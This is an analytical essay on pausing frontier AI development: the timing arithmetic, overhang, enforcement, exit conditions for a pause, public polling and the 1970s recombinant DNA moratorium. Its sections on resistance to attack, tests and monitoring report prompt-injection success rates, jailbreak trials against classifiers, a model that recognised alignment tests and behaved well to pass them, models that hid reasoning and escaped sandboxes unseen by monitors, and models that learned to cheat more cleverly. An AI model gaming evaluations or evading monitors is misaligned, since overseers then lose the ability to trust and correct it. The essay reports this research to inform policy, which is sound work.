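These waits are probably too short, even on Bostrom's own terms. He assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, because a constant rate of 2.5% gives a life expectancy of 40 years. The real figure is about 0.75%, since most living people are fairly young. Using that figure in his formula lengthens the best wait from eight months to about eleven years when the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. People now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, so the best wait is somewhat shorter than eleven years, but still much longer than eight months.

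The average also obscures conflicts between people's interests. A healthy 25-year-old would probably live through a ten-year wait for a safer system, but many 80-year-olds would die before it ended. Bostrom points out that old, sick and poor people have the most to gain from an early launch, so a policy that gives priority to the worst off should accept shorter delays.

### When future generations count

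All these figures leave out people not yet born. Critics in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström called the paper accelerationist and said he found that position abhorrent in the present circumstances. Bostrom replied that he does not believe only existing people matter, and that he was studying one part of a more complicated ethical view. In 2003 he had shown that if future people count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they make extinction less likely.

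By a rough calculation, if humanity would otherwise last another thousand years at its present size, with people living for 80 years, there would be 12.5 future people for every living one. Extinction would then mean the loss of 13.5 times as many lives as when only living people are counted. A year's delay would still lead to the deaths of 0.75% of living people, so it would have to reduce a small risk of extinction by only about 0.06 percentage points to make up for them. If humanity would last a million years, the required reduction falls to 0.00006 percentage points.

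By then, deaths from disease hardly affect the answer. The main danger of waiting is that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys humanity first. If the chance of that is 0.1% a year and superintelligence would remove it, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk from AI by at least about 0.1 percentage points. Binder (2021) weighed these two dangers against each other in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* and was surprised how easily an AI risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

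### The growth model

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, generalise this argument to all technology. They first assume that each level of technology carries some yearly risk of a catastrophe that ends civilisation. The total risk then depends on how long people spend at each level, so faster progress reduces it. If people stopped for good at a level with a risk of 0.1% a year, civilisation would have a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and less than a 1% chance of lasting five thousand.

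The economists then take policy into account. As people get richer, a little more consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. The risk can therefore rise at first and later fall, as pollution has in some countries. In the economists' worked example, a sudden leap ten years ahead raises the chance of long-term survival from about 65% to 65.7%. In their 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically positive and could easily be high.

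Some readers have taken Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model as an argument against pausing AI. *AI acceleration*, an article in the pro-growth newsletter Faster, Please!, suggests that slowing AI may be the biggest risk of all. 2PM's business blog post *Strategy* (2026) argues that freezing progress makes catastrophe mathematically certain. In the model, that is true only if the freeze is permanent and covers all technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say it may be safer to hold back a particular dangerous technology while speeding up others, which is what an AI pause attempts.

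The result is also much weaker when the danger comes from developing a technology rather than living with it. Depending on the version of the model, going faster then either makes no difference or raises the risk, and stopping completely is always safest. Many people who fear superintelligence fear this kind of danger. Even under the worked example's assumptions, a ten-year standstill would lower the chance of survival by only about 0.65 percentage points, so a ten-year pause that cut the risk from AI by one percentage point would be worth it.

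Higher incomes are a weaker reason to develop AI quickly than longer lives are. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that a planner with more than modest risk aversion would accept very little extinction risk, however much AI sped up growth. The Stanford economist Chad Jones reached a similar conclusion but made an exception for AI that helps people live longer, because both the gain and the loss are then measured in lives.

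Advocates answer that both PauseAI's and MIRI's proposals leave room for medical AI. This only partly meets the objection, since Bostrom's 1,400 years depend on superintelligence. But the benefits are still largely promises. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports Amodei's concession that AI companies "haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world". Amodei was arguing with Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI and who said that a regulator would leave models queuing for approval and handicap the US against China.

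### Whether safety research needs frontier models

Each of these calculations depends on how much a year of research reduces the risk. Bostrom thinks a year of research now would achieve far less than a year spent with the finished system, when researchers could test the system itself rather than its predecessors and use it to help with the work. He calls this a "safety windfall". In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the next twelve months, then more slowly. He therefore recommends moving quickly to the point where superintelligence is possible and pausing there, usually for between a few months and a few years.

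PauseAI accepts that researchers may need to learn from larger models, which is one reason its treaty allows approved training runs. MIRI fears that the system Bostrom wants to study will not be safe to study, because a sufficiently capable model might deceive its testers or escape. Bostrom's plan also requires companies to stop when they have the most to lose by stopping. If they could not be trusted to do that, an earlier pause might still be better, even if it were less productive.

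Nobody has measured how productive safety research is. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the Texas A&M economist Gan explores what follows from different guesses. Gan starts from the AI Futures Project's example of a 75% risk if development proceeds at full speed. If a developer delayed by up to a year and put its spare computing power into safety research, the risk could fall to 8%. But the scenario assumes that safety research is as productive at the start as it is later. If Bostrom is right about the windfall, an early pause would reduce the risk by less.

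### Overhang

A pause could make the dangerous period of AI development more abrupt. Companies may still accumulate better chips, algorithms and data during the pause. When it ends, they can use everything at once, and AI may improve more in a few months than it would have in years of steady development. People would also have had no chance to get used to the models in between.

PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* quotes the AI researcher Nora Belrose's estimate that if the computing power a dollar buys keeps doubling every two and a half years, it will be 16 times greater after ten years and 256 times greater after twenty. Better algorithms add to this. At the threefold yearly gain that MIRI cites, a developer could do about 16 times as much with the same budget after a two-year pause, a factor of 1.7 from chips and 9 from algorithms. The real gain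 would probably be smaller, since a pause would stop many of the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

Overhang can also undermine a pause before it ends. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assumes that installed computing power keeps doubling every six months. In its example, a secret project that starts six months behind would need a year to catch up with a leader that had just stopped, but two years into the pause, such a project would need less than six months.

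PauseAI acknowledges that an overhang is a serious concern, though it thinks there are strong arguments that one is unlikely. It would also pause the relevant improvements in hardware and algorithms, and would not restart training until people knew how to build safe AI. MIRI would track chips and forbid some research. A ban on large training runs should also reduce demand for new chips, although companies would still buy many to run existing models.

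Governments could also lift the limits gradually. Gan's work on risk ceilings describes a scenario in which extra computing power might even help. A developer that starts a year late can repeat the original development path at its original speed with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and spend much of the rest on safety. But somebody would have to stop it from using the surplus to go faster.

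### Power for the enforcers

Pausing work on chips and algorithms as well as training would require a lot of policing. Bostrom warns that a control system strong enough to enforce a pause could push the world towards totalitarianism. A government might also exempt its own military, which would move AI development out of public view and towards destructive uses. In a related complaint in Fortune, Sacks accuses Amodei of thinking frontier AI is too powerful to distribute.

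Advocates reply that letting AI development continue also concentrates power. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects that an uncoordinated burst of AI progress could leave a few companies or governments with runaway power. He would let an industry consortium enforce delays, with independent evaluators and a narrow exemption from antitrust law. Mowshowitz accepts that any way of steering AI gives some group power, but doubts that a liberal society would survive if nobody could steer systems that outperform people at everything. PauseAI disowns proposals to put all AI development in a single organisation.

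The power to forbid training is much smaller than the power a superintelligence might give its owner. But the owner's power is still hypothetical, while a government that signed MIRI's agreement would begin watching researchers and inspecting data centres almost immediately.

### The pause that never ends

A moratorium might also last long after the reason for it had gone. Bostrom describes how this could happen without anyone deciding on a permanent ban, if each generation of leaders is healthy enough to prefer waiting another few decades. The risk is greatest under a strict worldwide agreement, because no country could continue the work and show that it was safe. Looser enforcement avoids that problem but makes it easier for the least cooperative states to continue in secret.

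On Bostrom's assumptions, a pause that became permanent would be a large loss. With a 20% risk of catastrophe, launching now gives the average living person an expected 1,120 more years of life, against 40 under a permanent ban. Each percentage point of chance that a pause becomes permanent therefore cancels the benefit of cutting the risk of catastrophe by almost 0.8 points. The loss is much smaller if future generations count, since people would go on being born under a ban and a later generation could lift it, whereas extinction is irreversible.

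PauseAI responds by stating in advance when development should resume and by proposing to ban only the largest general models. But it would have development resume only once people can build provably safe AI, which may be impossible. This will not reassure someone who shares Bostrom's hopes, because Bostrom would launch a system that still carried some risk.

### The objection from AI ethics

Some of the earliest critics of the 2023 letter wanted more regulation of AI, but of a different kind. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell had written a paper on the dangers of large language models, which the letter cited. They replied within days that the letter's talk of powerful future minds drew attention away from what companies were already doing: exploiting workers, taking people's data, flooding the internet with synthetic media and concentrating power in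 a few hands. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products do.

Advocates reply that governments can deal with both kinds of harm, and some evidence suggests that the public can worry about both. In experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed headlines about AI to about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about extinction made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. The experiments measured opinions, though, and legislators have limited time to act on them. Sanders's data-centre bill tries to cover both kinds of harm.

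The Hugging Face attack makes it harder to dismiss loss of control as science fiction. It also supports the ethics researchers' view that responsibility lies with companies, since OpenAI had reduced the safeguards and failed to notice the attack for days. A liability law would address such failures without requiring agreement on how likely extinction is.

### Whether the companies want to protect themselves

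When companies themselves call for a slowdown, many people suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists this among the criticisms of the "Pacing the Frontier" letter and treats all of them as having merit. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion, days before its June report on slowing AI.

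In The Tribune's *Is Amodei's call for an AI pause self-serving*, Gabriela Ramos, a former senior UNESCO official, welcomes Amodei's appeal but suspects it may be an attempt to pre-empt government regulation. She asks who would choose the embedded evaluators, and objects to letting companies that profit from AI decide how much risk everyone else should accept. Ramos wants the government to call the slowdown and use the time to build an independent regulator.

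Some of Amodei's proposals would suit Anthropic better than others. In June he called for binding tests modelled on those of the American aviation regulator. Large companies can afford such tests more easily than small ones, so the tests might well keep out competitors. But the 60-to-90-day wait he proposed in November would apply to the makers of new frontier models and give trailing companies time to catch up.

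The charge hardly applies to PauseAI or MIRI, because they would stop Anthropic along with everyone else. We also can't judge whether a company's warning is true from its motive, but the motive is a good reason not to let the company write the tests or decide when it has passed them.

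## What would have to be shown before a pause ends

Most advocates of a halt expect it to end eventually, but few have worked out how to tell when it should. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) compares seven kinds of exit condition and recommends a way to develop workable ones. He surveyed weapons and environmental treaties and found none with criteria for declaring its purpose achieved, so drafters of an AI agreement would have little to copy.

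### Loosening a limit and ending it

Finke assumes that NATO's members and China agree to cap training compute, much as MIRI proposes. Officials can raise such a cap in steps. A relaxation condition must be met before they raise it, and a termination condition must be met before the agreement ends for good. Since a high enough cap has the same effect as no cap, Finke treats termination as a special case of relaxation.

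A fixed compute cap also becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve, because developers can train more capable models with the same compute. Unless officials kept lowering the cap or restricted research, as MIRI wants, the pause would weaken without anyone having shown that the conditions for ending it were met.

### Finke's criteria and ratings

Finke judges each condition by four criteria:

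- Accuracy: the condition holds only when the danger really has fallen far enough, even if people with money at stake are trying to satisfy it cheaply.
- Verifiability: every member can tell whether it holds, from evidence they all trust.
- Preservation of sovereignty: a government that changes its mind about AI has a lawful way out, and so less reason to cheat.
- Precedent: similar conditions have worked in earlier agreements.

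Accuracy and verifiability often conflict. Everyone can check whether five years have passed, but that isn't evidence that AI has become safe. Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, on the assumption that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s and also expect large economic gains from it. A less frightened government would care more about keeping its freedom to leave.

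| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| No relaxation condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
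| Leaving the conditions to be written later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Some of these ratings are generous. Finke gives "no incidents" a medium score for accuracy, though he thinks a period without incidents under restrictions may not show that unrestricted development would be safe. The high score for verifiability is also doubtful, because people often dispute whether an AI system, its user or its maker caused the harm. One tracker that Finke cites counted 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 to malicious people. Governments could not wait for incidents to reach zero, so they would have to agree on how many to tolerate.

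Only progress in preparedness scores high on accuracy. Finke uses "preparedness" to mean everything that lowers the risk, including alignment research, defences against AI-driven cyberattacks and plans for mass unemployment. He admits that nobody yet knows how best to tell when there has been enough progress.

### Five years to write the conditions

Finke proposes imposing the cap first and writing the conditions for relaxing it afterwards. The agreement would last five years. During that time, its members would set up an organisation to propose the conditions and later judge whether they are met. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic changes to society, and the members would have to accept them. If the members still could not agree on conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement for two more years or end it.

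This gives researchers time to see how a cap affects safety work before anyone sets the standard. Its weakness is that the agreement ends by default, so a government that wants it to end need only reject every condition and refuse the extension. Under MIRI's draft, the limits continue by default, and either the US or China can veto any change. Finke suggests that a chosen group of members could approve the conditions if unanimity looked unlikely, but neither the US nor China would readily accept being left out of that group.

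A member could also withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events. Finke bases this period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre for them. Members must be free to respond before it overtakes them. The fastest announced schedule for a gigawatt-scale site is 12 months, but the quickest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four, so Finke chooses four. That is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements in a study he cites.

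The calculation only works if members notice the construction as soon as it starts. If they found out two months late, the outsider would finish two months before they were free to act. Finke also assumes a high cap, roughly what one American data centre contributes to a frontier training run. MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is much lower. A thousand H100 chips could reach it in about three weeks using only around 1.4 megawatts, so an existing building might be able to house them. Under that cap, Finke's reasoning would imply a much shorter notice period.

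MIRI wants a departing country to give 12 months' notice and disable its large chip clusters before it leaves. MIRI is mainly worried that members will leave to race, while Finke worries that they will be stuck in the agreement as an outsider catches up. He would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

### Whose consensus, and about what

FLI would keep its ban until there is "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably". A government that adopted this condition would have to decide who counts as an expert. Many of the people who know frontier models best work for the companies that build them or have close ties to them. Paul Christiano helped invent the method that made ChatGPT possible, ran safety at the US government's main AI agency until 2026 and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.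 A strict rule on conflicts of interest would exclude him. Yet in lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he put the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. Someone's employer is therefore a poor guide to their opinion, but a council full of company staff would still have little credibility.

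How broadly the field is defined also matters. In autumn 2026 the research company Goodfire announced that the insides of language models were much easier to understand than most researchers had thought. According to one observer quoted in Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything*, OpenAI staff who do not work on the subject greeted this as a historic breakthrough, while specialists thought it was fine. A vote of AI scientists in general might have come out very differently from a vote of specialists.

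The council would also need a precise question. Finke considers asking it for the chance of human extinction over, say, the next 25 years. As he words it, the agreement should end if the council finds the risk substantially lower with the agreement than without it. That must be a slip, because such a finding would be a reason to keep the agreement. It would make sense to end the agreement when it no longer makes much difference to the risk. Even then, a government might weigh unemployment against extinction differently from the council, or be more cautious.

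Narrower questions would be easier to answer. Finke suggests a list of unsolved problems, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, which the council would tick off as researchers solved them. But the list could omit the problem that turns out to matter most. FLI's wording also requires more than solved problems, since scientists would have to agree that superintelligence *will* be built safely. That is partly a forecast about how companies and governments will behave, and computer scientists have no special authority on that.

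Experts also disagree about how large the risk is. Scher and colleagues quote Bengio's estimate of a 20% chance of catastrophe and Amodei's of 10 to 25%, while other scientists put it close to zero. The method a government uses to combine such estimates can decide whether a ban ends. Suppose it will lift the ban at 2% or below, and a council of five gives answers of 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 10% and 50%. The ban ends if the government uses the median, which is 1%, but stays if it uses the average, which is about 12%. Finke would like a survey of American and Chinese experts on the risks and the most promising remedies. He expects contradictory answers for now, but thinks opinions will converge as the risks become clearer.

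### Proofs of safety

PauseAI wants development to resume only when people can build provably safe AI. Finke's example of what this might involve comes from Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Researchers would extract the algorithm that a trained network has learned, rewrite it as ordinary code, and attach a mathematical proof that the code meets a safety requirement. A simple program would check the proof before the system could run. To meet PauseAI's condition, a developer might have to do this for a system that delivers a large part of the economic benefit of unrestricted AI.

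The proof would be easier to check than to produce. Producing it would require extracting the model's whole algorithm, which nobody has done for a frontier model. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), Turner, Wu and Batson studied a one-layer model they had trained for the purpose, and were still trying to separate the connections that matter from those that only appear to. Someone would also have to define harm mathematically. A proof might only put an upper limit on the chance of harm, which would have to be extremely low. If a system gives a billion answers a day and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of being harmful, it produces one harmful answer a day on average. Finke notes that many developers treat provable safety as out of reach.

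### Resistance to attack

A more practical condition would be that skilled testers fail to make a capable model produce harmful output. Finke discusses a trial of constitutional classifiers, filters that Anthropic developed to block such output. In about 3,000 hours of testing, no tester got harmful answers in all ten test cases, though testers succeeded in many individual cases. In a challenge open to anyone, several people succeeded in all ten within five days.

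Even if testers never succeed in 3,000 hours, the usual statistical rule gives 95% confidence only that they would succeed less than once per 1,000 hours on average. At that rate, attackers who spent a million hours on the released system could still succeed up to a thousand times, and they may be cleverer than the testers.

Current models differ widely in how often attackers can change their behaviour by inserting hostile instructions. In tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, such attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to Fakti.bg's *Някои AI модели лъжат, за да постигнат по-високи резултати* (December 2026). Even at 2.3%, an attacker who tried a hundred times would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once, if every attempt had the same independent chance. This kind of test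 also covers only misuse by people, and a model that refused every hostile instruction could still pursue aims of its own.

### A full explanation of how a model works

To address that danger, Finke's third technical example would require researchers to break a model's computation into parts people can understand and show that those parts account for everything the model does. This was the original goal of mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network. Amodei once hoped for something like an MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's workings before AI became overwhelmingly powerful.

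Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that researchers failed to find single neurons that stood for single concepts. In 2023 they had some success with combinations of neurons, which they called features. But different teams then produced different maps of the same model, and a feature that seemed to mean "God" also responded to text that was only vaguely religious, or not religious at all.

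Two of the leading interpretability teams have since changed their priorities. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved from trying to fully reverse-engineer models to problems on which it could make measurable progress. Anthropic's team made a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours work likely to help with safety within about 18 months, partly because models have begun to misbehave in ways that need investigating now. An exit condition that requires a complete account of a model's mechanisms, which has proved difficult to produce, would therefore depend on research that two of the best-placed teams no longer treat as their main goal.

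Goodfire's results are the best reason for optimism. The company estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main function and another 7% or so have two. (A neuron can be active in a positive or a negative direction, and each direction counts as a pole.) *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. But a list of what each part does does not yet explain how the parts produce a decision, and nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the neurons in their closed models are as specialized. The remaining 3% also matters, because in a network with a million neurons it would amount to tens of thousands of poles. Mowshowitz thinks the work is important but does not expect it to solve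 interpretability soon.

Translating a model's internal activity into text is going better. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a pattern of activity in words and another to reconstruct the pattern from the description. If the reconstruction is close, the words must have carried much of the information. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output did not mention this. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward true descriptions. Anthropic uses monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

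### Tests and monitoring

If nobody can fully explain a model, governments might settle for good behaviour in tests. Nanda and colleagues describe a case in which such tests were misleading. Anthropic's alignment tests found no misbehaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the model had become better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. When researchers suppressed the internal signal associated with that recognition, the misbehaviour rate rose to about 8%. An official who saw only the first result would have had good reason to lift the pause.

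Alternatively, development could resume as long as monitors can catch a misbehaving system in time. The usual method is to have one AI model read another's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down while working. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests frontier models before release, reported on 2 December 2026 that this method is becoming less dependable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes models that increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have more control over what their reasoning shows. In weak simulated sandboxes, recent models more often escaped without alerting a monitor that saw only their actions. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of these safeguards are weakening faster than the institute had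 expected.

AISI states that alignment is not solved. Its leaders wrote to the prime minister on 30 November that they had no reliable evidence that existing safeguards would control more powerful systems, according to Inc. Russia (2026). They added that they did not know when or how sharply AI progress would speed up.

These findings are strong evidence that no technical condition proposed so far could be met today. They also mean that a condition based on monitoring would have to be met separately for each new generation of models, since a method that works on one model may fail on its successor. During a pause, the models would at least stay the same while researchers improved the monitors. MIRI's demand for a "years-long track record" of solved alignment problems has the same difficulty, because researchers would build that record mostly on models no stronger than today's, when the aim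 is to establish that the methods work on stronger ones.

### What "public buy-in" would mean

*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (Bryson Gillette, 2025), a poll that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) released with its 2025 statement, found that 64% of American adults were "not bought in" to superhuman AI. That figure combines people who think nobody should ever develop it with people who would allow it once it is confirmed that it can be controlled and made safe. FLI (2025) summarised this as 64% opposing development until it is proven safe, and Hardin's press release changed the condition to "scientific agreement" that it is safe. Bryson Gillette had not asked respondents about scientific agreement, and no proof would satisfy the 30% who answered "never".

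Other polls asked different questions. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) asked whether people might use AI dangerously. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* reports an older poll that asked whether regulation should actively prevent superintelligence.

| Poll | Sample and date | Question | Result |
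|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette | 2,000 US adults, 29 September to 5 October 2025 | How superhuman AI should be developed | 64% never (30%) or only once confirmed safe; 16% in between; 16% by normal business processes or as fast as possible |
| Bryson Gillette | The same | Support for an immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds |
| Bryson Gillette | The same | Support for slow, heavily regulated development | Nearly three-quarters |
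| Demand Progress | 2,000 US adults, 6 to 11 September 2025 | Whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous" in the next few years | 63% yes, 17% no, 20% unsure |
| PC Gamer | US voters, older poll | Whether regulation should aim to prevent superintelligence | 63% agree, 16% disagree, 21% don't know |

The 63% results in two of these polls measure different opinions, since someone can think AI is dangerous without wanting to prevent superintelligence. In the FLI poll, a majority supported a pause and a majority supported continued development under heavy regulation, so many respondents must have supported both. Among respondents who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development, although heavy regulation was their most popular option. These results suggest general unease more than a settled preference for one policy.

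The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) asked 2,519 adults broader questions in a survey that began two days after FLI's poll ended, and found that people saw both risks and benefits. In March 2026, a national poll by Quinnipiac University (2026) found more concern than excitement about AI, and a slight majority said it was developing faster than they had expected. FLI's condition raises the question of whether scientists should build superintelligence if they agree that they can do so safely. A government cannot tell from these results how people would answer it.

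The FLI poll gives a rough idea of how much support is possible. If everyone who wanted safety confirmed were satisfied, they and the people already in favour would make up 50% of adults (34% plus 16%). Adding the 16% in between could bring support to about two-thirds. Nobody has set a threshold for "strong" buy-in. If it were 50%, the lower estimate would be within the poll's 2.2-point margin of error of that threshold.

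A poll is also a weak form of consent, because respondents answer in a few minutes and nothing depends on what they say. A referendum would be more serious, but the US Constitution doesn't provide for a national one. The closest practical equivalent is probably a vote in Congress after an election fought partly on the issue. Governments could first convene a citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen people hear evidence for several weeks, and publish its verdict before the vote. They would need to set the question and the required majority before the pause began, when nobody knew which wording would favour their side.

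Consent would be even harder to establish across borders. Nearly all the polling comes from the US and Britain. If the US and China led the agreement, Chinese citizens would have no free vote on ending it, and people elsewhere would have no vote at all. PauseAI's plan to let a large coalition of countries block a release would help by giving those countries' governments a say, but it would not ask the public directly.

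### When the condition is an institution

Sanders and Casar would end their pause once a new federal department had staff and rules, and Sanders's data-centre moratorium would end once Congress had passed certain laws. Anyone can check whether a department exists, but its existence does not make any model safer. Finke has a similar reservation about the global AI project on MIRI's list, which would reduce the pressure to race but would still have to decide when it was safe to continue.

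The department would have the power to refuse later models, so once the pause ended, a regulator would judge safety instead of the companies. That would be an improvement if the regulator had a good standard to apply. At present, developers set their own level of acceptable risk and outsiders often cannot check whether they keep to it, as AISI's leaders told the prime minister. AISI plans to publish draft voluntary standards soon. A department in a hurry might adopt whatever the companies already use.

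The White House Accord on Super Intelligence shows how weak an oversight arrangement can be. Six companies signed the one-page accord in September 2026. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Vishal Mathur (2026), in *AI’s familiar chorus, 2048-bit RSA and agentic shopping isn’t for everyone*. If a pause were to end once companies were "under oversight", their lawyers could argue that the accord met that condition.

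Amodei's proposed law comes closer to tracking safety. It would bar companies from training or deploying a model beyond a set level of capability without corresponding improvements in safety and security, as Barkha Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (2026). Judging whether the improvements are "corresponding" would require measuring both capability and safety. OpenAI has suggested measuring progress by the perplexity of its base models, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text (Mowshowitz's *AI #197*). Nobody has a comparable number for safety, so a regulator could tell that a model had become more capable but not whether its safeguards had kept up. Osborne and Barez argue in *Flying blind into the AI age* (2026) that better tools for measuring safety are urgently needed.

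Anthropic's postponed training run would fail a test of verifiability. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that no outsider saw the original November date or will see the run begin, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment work is good enough. However, the company mentioned a delay of more than a month in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement could bring legal penalties. This is decent evidence that the delay was real, but it doesn't show that the reason for the delay no longer applies.

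### How each side could cheat

Finke expects companies to work hard to satisfy an exit condition, whatever its purpose, and others to spend money prolonging a pause that is no longer needed. A fixed end date is the easiest condition to plan around. Companies that expected the pause to lapse could prepare a large training run in advance, and both sides would concentrate their lobbying on the same few months.

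If an expert council decided when a pause ends, companies and opponents of ending it would try to influence who was appointed and how they voted. Companies could fund the research of likely members or hire them after they served, while opponents could nominate people who would never accept any evidence as sufficient. Publishing every member's reasons would reduce these problems a little.

Technical tests give companies a reason to train models specifically to pass them. Christiano warns that when developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, so a company might produce a model that passes for the wrong reason without intending to deceive anyone. Using secret tests and new testers each time would make it harder for such models to pass. People who wanted to prolong the pause could add a new problem to the list of those that must be solved before it ends whenever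 researchers solved one, or deny researchers the computing power they needed to solve the rest.

Public support depends heavily on which question is asked. In the FLI poll, 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, and 66% called the possible extinction of humanity a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. Either side could commission an honest poll that produced a favorable result. Tegmark used the finding that 5% supported fast, unregulated development to claim that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", but that 95% includes everyone who was unsure.

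If a pause ended once a new government department was set up, a president could rush or stall the department. If ending it required certain countries to join a global AI project, one of them could stay out to keep the restrictions in force. If ending it required a period without incidents, companies would have a reason to hide incidents or blame users for them, and Finke points out that someone who wanted the pause to continue could cause an incident on purpose.

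Requiring several conditions at once, as FLI and MIRI do, protects mainly against lifting a pause too early. Suppose that each of four independent conditions has a 20% chance of being wrongly declared met while AI is still dangerous. The chance of wrongly declaring all four met is then 0.16%. But if AI has become safe and each condition has a 70% chance of being recognised as met, the chance of recognising all four is only 24%. Anyone who wants to keep the pause also needs to block just one condition.

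## How earlier moratoria and arms treaties ended

Nobody has yet had to decide when to lift a long moratorium on AI, but scientists and governments have faced that decision in other fields. Two well-known pauses in biology ended once there were written rules for the work, although much about the danger was still unknown. Arms limits have more often ended because a government decided it would do better without them. The moratorium on commercial whaling has lasted forty years, although it came with a promise to reconsider it within a few.

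### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1975

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow the result in *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Some feared that a laboratory strain carrying a cancer gene or antibiotic resistance might escape and spread. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, or that would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They asked only for careful thought before putting other animal DNA into bacteria.

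The pause was to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards "or until adequate methods are developed" to stop the molecules from spreading. The second condition allowed work to resume while the hazards were still unknown. Berg's group also asked for an international meeting early the next year, which set a time to reconsider the pause.

Many scientists protested the recombinant DNA moratorium, but all of them observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Seven months later, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, with lawyers and 16 journalists present. They agreed, though not unanimously, that most of the work should go ahead, even though they had not found it safe. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) wrote in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA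 Molecules* that the hazards were extremely difficult to evaluate and that this ignorance was the reason for caution.

The conference sorted experiments into four levels of risk and matched each to a level of containment. At the lowest level, researchers had to wear laboratory coats and could not eat at the bench. At the highest, they had to work behind airlocks and shower on the way out. A few experiments stayed off limits, including copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

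The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research in the United States, turned the recommendations into detailed guidelines in July 1976. For some experiments it required a strain of *E. coli* so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Within a few years, experience showed that the dangers were minimal, and the NIH loosened the rules. It did not publish a draft replacement for the guidelines until August 2026 (*Request for Comment*, 2026).

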